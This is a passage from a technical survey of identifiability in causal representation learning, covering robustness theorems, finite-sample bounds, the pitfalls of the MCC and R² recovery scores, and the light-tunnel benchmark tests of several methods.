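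Having enough tokens does not guarantee that the condition holds. *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample with two dimensions and three tokens, which is exactly enough. The weight vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first from the others leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line. The first coordinate of φ(x) adds the same amount to all three scores and cancels, so another model can distort it in any way, for example by adding a wave, and still give each next token the same probability. The second coordinate remains fixed.

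Anyone with a model's weights can test the token part of the condition by computing the rank of the matrix of weight differences. A trained model has so many tokens that the rank is probably full, but full rank is a weak requirement. If the weight differences along some direction never exceed 0.01, the rank can still be full, but moving φ(x) by one unit in that direction changes no log-odds by more than 0.01. Two models could therefore differ considerably in that direction and still make nearly the same predictions.

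Exact agreement is harder to achieve, because separately trained language models do not give identical probabilities. After most beginnings of a sentence, only a few next tokens are plausible, and Nielsen and colleagues identify this as a case in which models with similar likelihoods can have very different representations.

Trained networks may nevertheless behave better than the worst case. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* reports that representations come closer to being linearly related as the network and the data set grow. Nielsen and colleagues found the same trend in a small classification task, where they trained networks of width 16 to 256 with 20 random seeds each. The wider networks had more similar representations, and their predictions were closer under the paper's distance. Neither result comes with a theorem that explains it, so something about training,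 rather than the diversity condition, would have to account for the similarity.

### When the candidates do not include the truth

The piecewise-linear decoders of Kivva and colleagues can approximate a false solution outside their class arbitrarily closely. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) point out in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that the same is true of the polynomial decoders of Ahuja and colleagues, and of any class that can approximate every continuous injective decoder.

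Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this with two normal factors and a decoder that rotates each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This leaves the normal distribution unchanged. They approximated the decoder with a piecewise-linear function, which Kivva and colleagues' theorem identifies up to a linear map, and trained a VAE starting from the correct solution. Training moved the VAE to a plain rotation of the data. The theorem applied, but the difference in fit was too small to keep the VAE at the correct solution.

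Decoders that preserve small distances behave better. Such a decoder, a *local isometry*, changes the photograph by the same amount for a small step in any direction of the factor space, so its matrix of derivatives J satisfies JᵀJ = I. If the factors are independent and non-normal, an exact local isometry is identifiable up to order and sign. Let Θ measure how far the derivatives of the true decoder and its inverse are, on average, from those of a local isometry. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that for small Θ a learner can recover factors with

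MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect recovery and C does not depend on the decoder.

The proof has two steps. First, among all models that fit the data exactly, the learner picks the one whose decoder is closest to a local isometry, and a theorem from the study of elastic materials shows that the learned factors are then a linear function of the true ones plus an error proportional to Θ. Second, linear ICA separates the factors despite this small nonlinear error. The loss in correlation is quadratic in the error because an uncorrelated error of relative size η lowers a correlation from 1 to 1/√(1 + η²), or about 1 − η²/2. For example, a 10% error lowers the correlation by only about 0.005.

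Only the linear ICA step requires the factors to be independent. The first step needs a connected, bounded region of factor values on which the prior density stays between two positive limits, which is the bounded-prior condition without its limits on derivatives. So if furniture and room are correlated, the learner still recovers them up to a linear mixture and a small error, and might then use labels to isolate the furniture factor. But the constant C has no known value, finding the most isometric model is a hard optimisation problem, and the theorem assumes that the distribution of x is known exactly.

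A model's assumptions about noise can also be wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study noise that depends on the hidden factors. In a chest X-ray, for example, the hidden factor might be a disease and the noise might be how deeply the patient breathed in. The disease can affect the breath, which changes many parts of the image at once. This violates the assumption in earlier theorems that three groups of measurements from the image are independent given the disease.

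The paper summarises the violation in a number P and proves two results. If P is small compared with the differences that the method uses to tell factor values apart, recovery is exact, up to an invertible map. Otherwise the error is at most

(κP + κ′P′)/c,

where P′ and κ′ belong to the learned model, κ measures how much the calculation can amplify errors, and c how strongly the measurements respond to the factor.

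The exact result seems to need more than its stated conditions. Suppose the three groups are independent given a yes-or-no disease state z, and let z* be a copy of z with 1% of the values flipped at random. The same X-rays also fit a model in which z* is the true factor and the groups are slightly dependent given z*. No method can recover both z and z* exactly. An error bound avoids this problem because z and z* differ in only 1% of patients.

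### How much data recovery takes

The theorems with an auxiliary variable u also assume unlimited data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) gives the first finite-sample analysis of the method of Hyvärinen and colleagues, which trains a classifier to tell real pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones. The paper measures the remaining mixing by the size of the mixed second derivatives of the true factors with respect to the learned ones, which are all zero if each true factor depends on a single learned factor. It shows that the mixing shrinks as the sample grows. A more flexible network can represent the solution more accurately but needs more data to learn it.

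Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a sharper rate. To reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples must grow in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of factors and Δ measures how strongly u changes their distribution. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and halving the effect of u takes twice as much. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the problem, so it does not give an actual number of photographs.

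Jiang's simulations matched the predicted effects of d and Δ almost perfectly, but not the predicted effect of sample size. The theory predicts that the error falls like n^(−0.5), so a hundred times more data would cut it to a tenth. The best of 15 configurations had an exponent of −0.0014, so the same increase would lower the error by about 0.6%. Jiang attributes the gap to training, since the theory assumes that the network reaches the best possible fit to its sample.

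Results for linear decoders are only slightly more advanced. *Beyond identifiability* gives finite-sample guarantees for noiseless linear decoders with a number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, but it describes even basic questions of estimation in causal representation learning as poorly understood. It cites an earlier error bound, for environments that each change one factor, that falls as n^(−1/4) with sample size n, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. None of these bounds applies to the theorem for labelled photographs from a single domain.

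### What the scores measure

Researchers check recovery on data with known factors, usually with one of two scores. Let z₁, …, z_n be the true factors and ẑ₁, …, ẑ_n the learned ones. The *mean correlation coefficient* pairs each true factor with one learned factor so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then averages:

MCC = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|,

where π runs over all possible pairings. The other score is R², the share of explained variance that earlier experiments also reported:

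R² = Var(E[zᵢ | ẑ]) / Var(zᵢ).

*CausalVerse* (2025), a collection of realistic simulated images and videos with known factors, uses MCC to measure how well single factors are recovered and R² to measure how well blocks of factors are recovered.

Both scores can mislead. The table gives them for several representations a model might learn. The first four rows follow from the definitions, with s and v of variance 1. The last two come from tests in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), which used representations constructed with known faults instead of trained networks.

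| Learned representation | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ŝ = s, v̂ = v | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation of independent s and v by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 |
| ŝ = s + 0.5v, v̂ = v + 0.5s, independent s and v | 0.89 | 1 |
| The same mixture, correlation 0.9 between s and v | 0.99 | 1 |
| One of ten independent factors, the other nine missing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random numbers, with half as many dimensions as examples | 0.83 | about 0 |

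R² cannot detect linear mixing, because regression undoes it. MCC detects mixing when the factors are independent, but much less well when they are correlated, as furniture and rooms usually are. MCC also ignores missing factors if it counts only the pairs that it can form. It can also be high by chance, since with many dimensions and few examples some dimension will happen to correlate with each true factor. Joshi and colleagues advise against MCC when the representation has more than about a tenth as many dimensions as there are examples. A language model's representation with 4,096 dimensions, scored on a few hundred examples, far exceeds that limit.

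A high R² for predicting v from ŝ does not prove that v has leaked into ŝ. If s and v are correlated, as in the simulation of von Kügelgen and colleagues, an ŝ that recovers s perfectly also predicts v. For normal factors with a correlation of 0.9, the R² is 0.81.

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recover one of three causally related factors. Its output predicted that factor with an R² of 0.998 and the other two with scores of 0.75 and 0.80. When they mixed the other two factors into the output, the scores fell to 0.94, 0.54 and 0.66 respectively. Lower scores for the other factors are usually read as less mixing, so these results would wrongly suggest that the altered output contained less of them.

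Their alternative, T-MEX, tests for conditional independence. For desks and beds, it would test whether ŝ still depends on v among photographs with the same s, a dependence that block-identifiability rules out. The score is the number of tests whose results differ from what the theory predicts, and it averaged 0.12 for the good network and 2.0 for the spoiled one. Such tests lose power as the correlation grows, because the room then varies little among photographs with the same furniture.

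Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to ant videos from a randomised experiment on how exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming in single frames. Some models with an accuracy above 80% still had outputs that depended on exposure, given the true behaviour, and these models estimated the effect with significantly more bias than the others above 80%.

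All these scores require the true factors. When those are unknown, researchers compare separately trained runs, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes, but this measures only whether the runs agree.

### A light tunnel with known factors

Most methods pass tests on data that their inventors simulated to satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a physical test instead. Their light tunnel has a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarisers (filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them), a camera and several light sensors. The hidden factors are the three brightness levels and the two polariser angles, which the experimenters set. The observations are the images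 and sensor readings. The physics is simple enough that a small neural network can imitate the images convincingly.

The team chose three methods from different families and ran each on real data and on data from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel. The first is a contrastive method that learns from interventions on one factor at a time. The team gave it 10,000 images from each of six environments. The second learns from several views that share some of their factors, like the pairs of photographs discussed earlier. The third, CITRIS, learns from sequences labeled with the factor changed at each step. The table gives the scores of the contrastive method and CITRIS, averaged over five runs.

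| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS, R² for the matching factor | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for a wrong factor | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0 |

The contrastive method worked on the simulator but failed on the tunnel, so Gamella and colleagues could trace its failure to the decoder. The method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers and the sensors add noise whose relative strength depends on the polarisers. This noise probably obscures the small differences between distributions that the method relies on to detect interventions. Such noise also violates the additive-noise assumption in the theorem of Liu and colleagues.

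The multiview method recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which breaks its assumption of an injective decoder. It failed on the polariser angles, where its assumptions held better. One of the two views there was a sensor that reports the angle, so the method only had to find the same quantity in the images. A network with the same architecture could read the angles from the images when trained with the correct angles as labels, so the images contained the information that training without labels failed to extract. The method did no better on simulated data, so noise does not explain the failure.

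CITRIS failed on both the real and the simulated data, and the team could not find the cause. They did not choose among trained models with the criterion that CITRIS's inventors use, because it requires the true factors, and this may have put CITRIS at a disadvantage. They searched widely over settings, reproduced each method's original experiments and consulted some of the inventors, but they do not rule out that another architecture or more data would have helped.

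The tunnel tests only assumptions about the decoder. The experimenters chose the causal links among the five factors, so the test cannot show whether such links exist in nature in the form the methods assume. Gamella and colleagues also stress that only failure is informative, since a method that passed could still fail on a more complicated system.

Two studies have reused the tunnel for tasks on which a method can perform well without recovering the hidden factors. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) traces faults to their causes among 38 of the tunnel's variables. When the faulty variable was hidden, the task was to find the variables it directly affects, not to reconstruct its values. The paper's method scored 87% on this task, and the best alternative scored 73%. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the tunnel's sensors and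 images to study prediction under changed conditions.
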